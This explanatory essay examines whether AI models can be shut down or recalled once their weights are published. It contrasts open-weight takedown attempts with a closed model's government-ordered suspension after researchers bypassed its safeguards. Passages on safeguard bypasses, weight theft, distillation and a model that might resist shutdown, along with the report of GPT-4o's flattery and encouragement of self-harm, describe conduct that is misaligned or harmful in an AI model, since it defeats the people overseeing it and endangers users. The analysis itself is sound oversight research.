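# Open-weight release and the ability to shut an AI model down

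## What does it take to stop an AI model, and what changes once its weights are public?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. A closed model's weights stay with its developer and the hosts it has chosen, and everyone else uses the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight models, while Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Debates over the two kinds of release cover competition, privacy and misuse, among other issues, but this section is about stopping a model when something goes wrong after release. The developer of a closed model can turn off the service. Once a model's weights are public, other people have copies that the developer can't turn off. This seems to be true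 however capable the model is, so the most powerful systems may not be the hardest to shut down.

### A model as a file

A 2024 report on open-weight models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes weights as the numerical parameters that determine what output a model gives for a given input. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two open-weight models has about 117 billion parameters. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, which is expensive, but copying the trained model only requires downloading a 60.8 GiB file (about 65 gigabytes). The larger model fits in the memory of a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller model takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have.

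Here, a copy is a stored file of weights. It can sit on a disk for years without producing text or drawing power. An instance is a copy that somebody has loaded into memory and is running. One copy can be run as any number of instances, and stopping all of them leaves the copy intact and ready to load again. A holder is anyone who has a copy and the hardware to run it.

A model's deployment covers who holds the copies, what hardware the instances run on, and under whose authority they run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a range of deployments. The range starts with models that nobody outside the company can use, followed by chat applications, interfaces through which customers' software can send requests, and interfaces that also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further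 on their own data. In all of these the weights stay on the host's machines. At the other end are models that anyone can download, some with their training code and data. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the data and training code, but that makes little difference to stopping them, since the weights are what a holder needs to run the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become downloadable. Until then, a developer can still update filters, revoke access, watch for abuse or shut the system down.

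### What a host can do, and what publication leaves

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do if it discovers a problem after releasing a model. The developer can block particular users or admit only approved ones, cap the number of requests per hour, filter the answers, reduce the amount of text the model can take into account at once, or forbid some uses altogether. If none of that is enough, it can shut the model down, and the paper distinguishes several forms of shutdown. Taking the model off the market ends the service. Cutting the power to part of a data centre stops the instances there. Decommissioning goes further and destroys the stored data or the equipment, and a moratorium keeps anyone from putting the model back into use before an independent review.

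All of these measures depend on the host's position between the user and the model. Every request passes through the host's machines, so the host can inspect it, refuse it, or answer it with a different version of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

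O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses every means of control over that copy. A developer that also runs its open model as a service keeps all its means of control over the service. Other people also gain means of control over the copies they hold and the instances they run.

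| Means | Does the developer keep it after publication? | Who has it then, and over what? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | Only on a service it runs itself | A hosting company, over traffic on its own servers; on a private machine, only the holder |
| Rate limits | Only on a service it runs itself | Each hosting company, over its own customers |
| Suspending an account | Only on a service it runs itself | Hosting and cloud companies, over their own customers; a user who has the file can go elsewhere |
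| Filtering requests and answers | It can publish a filter along with the weights | Each holder, who can also switch the filter off |
| Patching | It can publish a corrected version | Each holder, who decides whether to install it |
| Rolling back to an earlier version | Only on a service it runs itself | Each holder, over its own instances |
| Ending the service | Only its own service | Each host or holder, over its own instances |
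| Deleting the weights | Only its own copies | Each holder, over its own copies |

How useful the last column is depends on where the model runs. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) distinguish between running a model on the holder's own machines, on a rented general cloud service, and through a company that specialises in serving models. The specialist company knows which models its customers are using, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. When holders use their own machines, the developer has no such company to work with. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how much a legal takedown request can achieve.

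Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Removal does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still count these platforms, together with the businesses that build on a model, as the main remaining means of control in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

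### Stop what, and by whom?

Whether an AI model can be shut down depends on what is to be stopped and who is trying to stop it. Suppose a hospital runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on its own server to summarise patients' notes, so that the notes never leave the building. The hospital's technician can stop that copy in seconds, but OpenAI cannot stop it. Neither of them can stop a copy running on a stranger's laptop.

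Stopping a model can mean stopping a single instance, a whole service with all its instances, or every copy anywhere. Only the last of these is a recall, which means ending the use of every copy, including stored copies that someone could start again. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model creates a new file, which remains even if the original is deleted. Fine-tuning can be cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, for less than $200 of computing. Whether a recall has to include fine-tuned versions depends on what was wrong with the original. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers who build on an open model inherit its flaws. If the fine-tuned versions share the flaw that prompted the recall, that is a reason to recall them too.

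A user can stop a model running on their own machine. A developer can stop the copies on its own servers and, by contract or request, some of those on its partners' servers. A state can give orders to users, developers, cloud companies and download sites. But it has to act through whoever has the hardware, so it must find those people and have authority over them.

Shutdownability is the ability of a named party to stop a named set of instances within a given time and keep them stopped. The definition includes keeping them stopped because a copy of the model remains after its instances stop, and someone else could load it later. Reach is the party's power over the hardware and copies involved, regardless of what the model does. In the hospital's case, the technician has reach over one server, and OpenAI has none over it.

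### The argument

With these terms the argument about open and closed models is short.

1. To recall a model, a party needs power over every copy of its weights.
2. Publishing the weights ends any one party's power over every copy.
3. Neither of these premises mentions how capable the model is.
4. So a modest model with public weights can be beyond recall, while a far stronger closed model, whose developer still has power over every copy, is not.

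Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. If recall means ending the use of every copy, a single file on a disk that those enforcing the recall can't reach is enough to prevent it, because whoever holds that file can make any number of copies.

Premise 2 is a factual claim made by sources with quite different sympathies. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are available for public download, there is no way to roll back all existing copies. The 2025 edition has nearly the same wording. Two years before the 2026 report, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that "open release of model weights is irreversible". They say a developer can work with distribution channels to halt further downloads but cannot revoke existing copies, which users may go on sharing directly with one another. NTIA likewise calls it difficult to "un-release" weights, and gives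 the example of Mistral AI, a French company that published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

Some researchers and companies that do not oppose open release also say that access to a model cannot be revoked once its weights are public. Kapoor and colleagues share this view, though they find the evidence of added risk from open models weak for several kinds of misuse. OpenAI says it cannot revoke access to its own open-weight models. Tse and colleagues, who include an open-weight developer, describe release as a one-way step because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. These writers argue mainly from how files spread, and less from a record of attempted withdrawals.

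Premise 2 covers leaks as well as deliberate releases. According to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), developers cannot shut down what others build with the weights in either case. The premise depends more on whether anyone downloads the weights than on whether they are posted. GitHub observed in a comment to NTIA that most of what people put on the public internet stays obscure. If nobody downloads the weights before the developer takes them down, the developer still has every copy.

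On premise 3, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists the impossibility of decommissioning an open-weight model as a source of risk in its own right. It explains that the developer no longer controls the model or its use, and doesn't mention what the model can do. People do bring up capability when they discuss why irreversibility matters. Bengio and colleagues, for example, worry that irreversibility makes harm harder to limit if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. Their worry is about the size of the harm, while premises 1 and 2 are about who has the files.

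OpenAI can revoke access to its closed o3 model but not to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss models. By two measures, gpt-oss-120b is a modest model. It averaged 81.3% on a test of knowledge in 14 languages, compared with 88.8% for o3. OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, and concluded that even then it fell short of the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity.

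A developer can recall a stronger closed model only if it has kept control of every copy, including those on its partners' machines. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advised developers to take particular care whenever a partner has access to the weights.

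## Has anyone managed to withdraw a published model?

Nobody seems to have recalled an AI model once its weights had spread. In the best-known attempts, a company took down the model's download page and other people posted the model again. This supports the premise that no single party can control every copy of a model after publication, but less strongly than it first appears, because hardly anyone has tried to delete the copies on other people's machines. Companies and regulators have mostly removed download pages or ended hosted services.

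### Removing a listing

In early 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers. The full model was online within days, according to a letter to Meta from two US senators, included in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

Meta responded with copyright complaints. On 20 March a contractor for the company sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), about a single repository, or project folder. By the next day GitHub had applied the complaint to that repository and every copy its users had made of it on the site, 403 repositories in total. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, also cautioned people against uploading the weights.

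This was quick, but a complaint to GitHub only covers GitHub, and the removal may not last. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* says the company does little more than check that a complaint meets the minimum legal requirements. If the user files a counter notice, GitHub restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant has gone to court. A developer that wants to keep a file off the site may therefore have to sue each user who objects.

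Leaked copies of LLaMA stayed in circulation. The OSAI Index, a catalogue that rates how open AI models are, mentions them in its entry on WizardLM, a model that Microsoft and Peking University released in April 2023. WizardLM's makers published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so nobody could use WizardLM without also having LLaMA. Within about a month of the takedown, developers were publishing work that depended on a file Meta had tried to restrict.

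A year later Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a successor to that model, and withdrew it within hours. The Microsoft Research Asia team responsible said it had "accidentally missed" a required safety test. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a news report that a Deployment Safety Board at Microsoft has to approve every model before release. Several people who downloaded WizardLM-2 before the withdrawal reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

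In *winner winner chicken dinner*, a discussion thread attached to one of these copies, a user hoped that Microsoft would return with a 70-billion-parameter version it had left out of the first release. If the user was right that it had been left out, Microsoft still controlled the larger version because it had never posted the file. Microsoft had lost control of the other version, which came from the same team in the same week, by posting it on a public website for a few hours.

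The withdrawal also drew attention to the model. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed the model must be toxic, and reports that many people posted copies. OctoAI, a company that ran models for business customers, had begun serving WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it, and continued to do so. It had a testing firm, Vijil, check the model for toxic output, the kind of test Microsoft had missed. WizardLM-2 passed 98.33% of the prompts, compared with 89.46% for the Mistral model on which Microsoft had built it. OctoAI was promoting its own service, and Vijil was its partner, so these scores deserve some caution. If they are right, the surviving copies were less toxic than a model already in public use. Microsoft didn't know that when it withdrew WizardLM-2, and could not have recalled the copies if the scores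 had been bad.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator that the company Runway created with funding from Stability AI, is a more serious case. IEEE Spectrum described it in 2024 as "particularly implicated" in the production of child sexual abuse material. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

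The same researchers had reported in December 2023 that LAION, a large index of online images used to train Stable Diffusion and other models, contained links to suspected abuse images. The nonprofit behind LAION took the index offline at once, and eight months later it issued a new version with more than 2,000 of these links removed. The new version helps with future models but doesn't change those already trained on the old one. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw those "tainted models" from distribution.

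Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, about two years after the model first appeared. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still there. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. Hugging Face had received an earlier takedown request for the model. In *Report: Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face flagged a possible rights dispute between Runway and Stability AI and said it was waiting for a formal legal request. The page stayed up until Runway removed it.

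The model was still easy to find. When the user aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum about the missing page, someone recommended a repository "with the same content". Replicate, a commercial host, still offered the model on its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page in January 2026.

Searching for identical files won't find every copy of a model. Comfy-Org's archive *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, for example, contains a file that it describes as "hash-identical" to Runway's original. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so a website could find every exact copy on its servers by searching for the original's hash. But that search would miss the converted version also in the archive, which works much like the original but has a different hash.

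The harm also seems to have continued. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that modified open-weight diffusion models (the class of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion) have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. One of their sources is a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to get such material removed from the internet. But their statement covers the whole class of models, and the report dates from the year of the withdrawal, so this evidence doesn't establish how much of the abuse since then has involved version 1.5. The model did remain easy to obtain for anyone who wanted to misuse it after Runway withdrew it.

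### Ending a service

In autumn 2025 US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had invented criminal allegations against her. In her first letter she told Google to "shut it down until you can control it". Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers to try out models, within hours of the letter's publication, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint* (2025). Developers could still send requests to Gemma through Google's programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

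Senator Marsha Blackburn was not satisfied. In her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she objected that developers had already exported the weights and were running them in hundreds of applications on platforms outside Google's control. She said more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though that figure probably counts downloads and includes many repeats. She also demanded that Google shut its AI models down completely until it could control them. Google could have done this with Gemini, its closed flagship, but could no longer do it with Gemma, the model she was complaining about. By Blackburn's own account, Gemini did not invent allegations when given the same question.

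In 2026 Google appears to have gone further and ended its hosted version of Gemma 3, an older generation. Users in *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reported that their requests had started to fail, while Gemma 4 still worked. One user asked Google to keep the older models because they had done their tasks perfectly. Anyone in the thread with suitable hardware could still have run Gemma 3 from the published weights, so the complaints suggest that ending a hosted service does affect people who rely on someone else's machines.

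Italy's action against DeepSeek in January 2025 also targeted a service, although datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* and others called it a ban. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data and gave it 20 days to answer, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority requested DeepSeek to provide information*. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante (2025) found this "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January ordered the company to limit its processing of Italian users' data. By then, DeepSeek's app was missing from Italian app stores, but its website still worked.

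The order, Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), is addressed to the two Chinese companies that run the DeepSeek chatbot. It did not cover the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, and the Garante had little reason to pursue them. Somebody who runs R1 on their own computer in Milan need not send any data to DeepSeek, which largely removes the privacy problem. South Korea's government also acted over data sent to China when it temporarily pulled the app from the country's app stores, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack*. Both governments wanted to stop a company from collecting data, which they could do without removing any copies of the model, so neither case counts as a failed recall.

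### How many copies would survive a recall?

Suppose someone tried to delete all 10,000 copies of a model, with a 99.9% chance of deleting each one, which is probably far better than any real campaign would manage. On average, 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 copies would survive. The chance that none would survive is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005% (one in 22,000).

The result depends heavily on the number of copies and on how thorough the deletion is:

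| Copies | Chance of deleting each one | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99.9999% | 0.01 | 99% |

A developer that notices a problem while only 20 people have the file has a fair chance of getting every copy back, if it can find them and they cooperate. With 10,000 copies, its chance of missing each one would have to be below one in a million for it to be 99% sure of getting them all back.

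These figures assume that deleting one copy doesn't change the chance that another is deleted, which isn't true of real copies. Suppose one cloud company holds all 10,000 copies, with a 99.9% chance of deleting them all and a 0.1% chance of deleting none. The average number of survivors is still 10, but the chance of a full recall is now 99.9%. Clustering of this kind makes a full recall much more likely than the table shows.

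The calculation also gives every copy the same chance of being deleted, but differences between holders make a recall less likely to succeed. If 9,990 holders always comply and ten never do, the overall deletion rate is again 99.9%, and the recall is certain to fail. This seems closer to what would happen with a popular model. The people who most want to keep it will have made backups, and some of them will live where no court order can be enforced against them.

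Someone with a single surviving copy can also copy it again, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Another Hugging Face user, ZXC172, posted a copy of Comfy-Org's copy on a page also titled *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. That copy was still online in July 2026, almost two years after Runway deleted the original.

Nobody knows how many copies of a popular model exist. Download counts are often far above 10,000, but they are unreliable because one server may download the same file many times, and they exclude copies that people share with each other.

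### What withdrawal does achieve

Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, even though this falls short of a recall. Deletions on Civitai, a website for sharing image models, give a rough measure of the effect. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 user-made models that imitated real people's appearance. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found about 5,000 such models that users had moved from Civitai to Hugging Face. If all of these came from the deleted batch, at most about a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face. The true survival rate must be higher, because this excludes private disks and other websites, but someone browsing casually would no longer have found most of the models.

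Old models also lose users, whether or not anyone withdraws them. After Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, the main replacement page was Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*. In late April 2025 it showed 3.77 million downloads of the standard model, a count that normally covers the past month. By early November the count had fallen 37%, to 2.36 million. Downloads of a variant that fills in missing parts of pictures fell 86%, from 3.31 million to 476,000.

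These are only two readings, and automated systems may account for many of the downloads. The decline is also hard to attribute to the withdrawal, because the replacement page was available throughout. The model's age seems a more likely cause. Comfy-Org describes the model as "several major generational upgrades behind" and says it keeps the archive partly so that people can test old software. ZXC172's copy of that archive had three downloads in a month.

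No comparable download count exists for Runway's page before its removal, so the immediate effect of the withdrawal is unclear. The nearest substitute is the number of likes. Runway's page had about 11,100 in July 2024, as preserved on Juno360219's *Delete* (2023), a user's proposed edit to that page. Its replacement had 515 in April 2025 and 886 by November 2025. Likes are a weak measure of use, and the original page had much longer to collect them, but the gap is consistent with a withdrawn model losing some of its casual users. The model was still downloaded 2.36 million times in a month, more than a year after its developer gave it up, which is a lot of use for a model from 2022.

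Declining use is also easier to reverse than deletion, because interest in a saved file can return. Withdrawals, or the fear of them, can increase the number of copies. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, for breaking its content policy. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that similar models were still on the site in November. By then Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, and some technology bloggers were urging people to save their favourite models while they could. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* reported that one of them advised saving even models too large for a person's current computer.

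Some withdrawals may have worked without anyone hearing of them, since a company that deletes an obscure model before anyone downloads it has no reason to announce the deletion. The withdrawals that reach the news involve models people wanted, and these are also the hardest to reverse. It would also be hard to prove that a recall of a popular model had succeeded, because a copy on an unplugged disk would go unnoticed until somebody ran or shared it.

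## Can a far more capable closed model really be stopped?

In June 2026 Anthropic cut off every customer from Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, less than five hours after the US government ordered it to restrict access. Anthropic had released the model three days earlier and thought the order was a mistake. A closed model can therefore be highly capable and still be stopped. But this shutdown depended on circumstances that may not hold for other closed models. Anthropic and its partners held the copies, the government could force Anthropic to act, and customers had another model to switch to.

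### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look like help with hacking. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, advertised Fable 5 as state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks tested.

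On Thursday evening Amazon warned US officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). According to Anthropic, the researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

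Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then phoned at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. The deadline passed with the models still online. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a written export-control directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

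The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. It did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Knowing a user's location would not have been enough, because the order covered a French engineer working in California but not her American colleague in the same office. Many requests also come from a company's software, with no individual logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing for clients, warned that internal tools and automated agents could pass on requests from foreign staff.

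Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers worldwide, partly because it didn't already know their nationalities. If it had, it might have gone on serving Americans.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, logged when he lost access to Fable 5. At 9:01 pm he could still use the model through Anthropic's website and coding tool. He then ran a script that sent it the word "hi" about once a minute. The model replied normally just before 9:58 pm, but the next request, at 9:59 pm, returned an error message directing him to Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. This was 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the directive. The log covers only one customer, but Axios also reported that users had lost access by about 10 pm.

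Fable 5 was also available through other companies' clouds. AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the notice, and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) puts it at 01:26 UTC, or 9:26 pm in Washington. Anthropic later promised to restore access through Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so it must have ended access there too, but it's less clear when it did so.

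On 26 June the government let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 for a limited group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Because Anthropic controlled the service, it could apply this fix for every user before restoring access.

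### How much stopped

Anthropic complained at the time that the government was "recalling a commercial model". That description is fair in the ordinary sense of taking a product off the market, but Anthropic kept the weights and later restarted the service. It could presumably have deleted its own copies and asked its partners to delete theirs, though the episode didn't test that.

The suspension on 12 June ended customers' access, but some instances probably kept running. Anthropic developed its new classifier during the suspension, and researchers from the US Commerce Department tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, which would be hard to do without the model.

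The order also applied only to the models it named. OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*, a summary of reporting about the programme, says that some banks and technology firms kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had given to Glasswing's roughly 200 members. If the government wanted to keep a particular skill out of the wrong hands, it needed to name every model that had that skill.

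Many models may have been able to find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that several weaker ones could, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company known for open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, who had seen Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it with her, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the report's contents. An administration official disagreed, telling Axios that no other model passed the bar Mythos had set. The shutdown did take place, and the dispute is over whether it was necessary.

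There is also no sign that Fable 5 resisted the shutdown, and its instances ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. The episode is good evidence that a company can withdraw a leading model from customers worldwide within hours, but much weaker evidence that it could withdraw a model that was trying to stay online.

### What has to be true

Stopping a closed model takes several steps, and each one can fail. Somebody has to notice a problem while stopping would still help. The operator (whoever runs the instances) then has to be willing to stop them, or someone has to be able to compel it. The operator can only stop the instances it can reach, so all copies must be in known hands. Finally, the losses from stopping must be small enough that the people in charge go through with it.

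Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach similar conditions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* by studying how safeguards fail. They write that a simple off switch works only if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They also ask whether the people responsible have effective authority to intervene. The paper covers far worse scenarios than the one in June, but the same conditions apply to an ordinary faulty product.

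On 12 June Anthropic's shutdown met the conditions well enough. It's less obvious that a future one would.

### Are all the copies in known hands?

If someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer can't shut down the stolen copy. A leak, like that of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, has the same effect.

Unlike a leak, a secret theft might create only one extra copy of a model, because a spy agency that stole it would have little reason to post it. A popular open-weight model has far more copies, but the holder of the stolen one would ignore any request to delete it, and the developer might never learn that the copy existed. There is no public sign that anyone has stolen Fable 5, but the shutdown on 12 June would have looked the same to Anthropic's customers if someone had.

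A model's size gives its developer some protection against theft. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Fable 5, but suppose its weights take up 2 terabytes, about 30 times as much as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take nearly four and a half hours. A developer that limits and watches its outgoing traffic has a reasonable chance of catching such a transfer. The chance is much lower if the thief has a faster connection, spreads the transfer over months, or walks out with a disk.

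A developer knows which partners hold copies of its model on their clouds, but it doesn't hold those copies itself. AWS customers could use Fable 5 through the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operated and could close directly, or through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's own service for running models. To cut off access through Bedrock, Anthropic had to ask Amazon, which complied that night. Amazon had also raised the alarm, so this was an unusually easy request. A partner that thought the order was mistaken, or that stood to lose a lot of business, might have taken longer.

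Other companies build services on top of these clouds. Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to check whether any provider was still sending requests to the suspended models through a managed service or secondary platform, but it didn't report that any provider had done so. Those requests should fail once the underlying host has switched a model off, which makes control of the host valuable.

The US military's copies are a harder case. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it could not monitor or technically control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and that it had no "kill switch". Newsday reported that the claim was about classified military networks. Anthropic had good reason to stress how little it could do, because it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to guard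 against sabotage. The claim is still plausible, because a company generally can't send commands into a classified network from outside.

Although these Claude models are closed, the Pentagon can stop them and Anthropic can't. They are like the gpt-oss-20b model that the hospital runs on its own server, except that there are probably only a few places to look for copies of them.

Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. If those figures are right, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A busy customer could easily have that many, so distillation may be hard to catch by looking at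 one account at a time. These are a company's allegations about its competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the training contributed to the rival models.

A distilled model has its own weights, so it keeps working after the original goes offline. Shutting down the original only prevents further distillation. Whether that matters depends on why somebody wanted the original stopped. A dangerous skill may carry over, at least in part, while a fault in the developer's own service would not. All three companies Anthropic accused have published weights for some of their models, so skills taken from a closed model can end up in files that nobody can take back.

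### Can anyone make the operator act?

On the morning of 12 June, Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5, and its source's account implies that it let the 90-minute deadline pass. It complied only when the government sent a legal order, and it said publicly that it disagreed.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic still complied within five hours. Its compliance is better evidence that a government can compel an AI company than a shutdown by a friendly company would have been.

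The government had a lot of leverage over Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco. Bove points out that the company relies on federal contracts and had recently filed for a stock-market listing, which open hostility with the administration could have endangered. Italy's regulator had much less leverage over DeepSeek, which denied that European law applied to it. A closed model may therefore be easy for one government to stop and very hard for another. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. They had no say in when Fable 5 went offline or came back.

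Forcing an operator to shut a model down also works badly when the operator is the government. If the Pentagon wanted to keep running a model that Anthropic considered unsafe, Anthropic could complain, refuse to supply new versions or go to court. None of these would stop the instances already running unless a judge or a more senior official ordered the Pentagon to shut them down.

Export controls were an awkward legal tool for this. They restrict who may receive a technology, but the government's stated worry was that people could get around the model's safeguards, which Americans could do too. The order stopped everyone only because Anthropic couldn't separate its customers by nationality. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants them to do it through a process set out in law. Greenberg Traurig called this the first known case of the United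 States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

### Is the cost tolerable?

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release. Few customers can have come to depend on it by then, and Opus 4.8 was still available. Shutting down a leading model will probably never be much easier than it was in those circumstances.

Even so, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of Mythos had weakened the cyber defences of allies around the world. Mythos 5, the version for defenders, came back first, and only for US organisations.

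A model that people have used for years can be harder to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who thought of the model as a friend or companion, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months later, in February 2026, despite renewed protests.

OpenAI had no technical difficulty in switching GPT-4o off. It reversed its decision because customers were unhappy, and it had no pressing reason to hold out, since it was only replacing an old product. A company facing a serious danger might have ignored the complaints. But many users didn't want the newer and generally more capable model they already had, because they missed GPT-4o's particular manner. A replacement that does the same tasks doesn't remove this kind of dependence. OpenAI also had to correct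 GPT-4o's excessive flattery in April 2025, and a fault like that makes a model harder to withdraw if it makes users fond of it.

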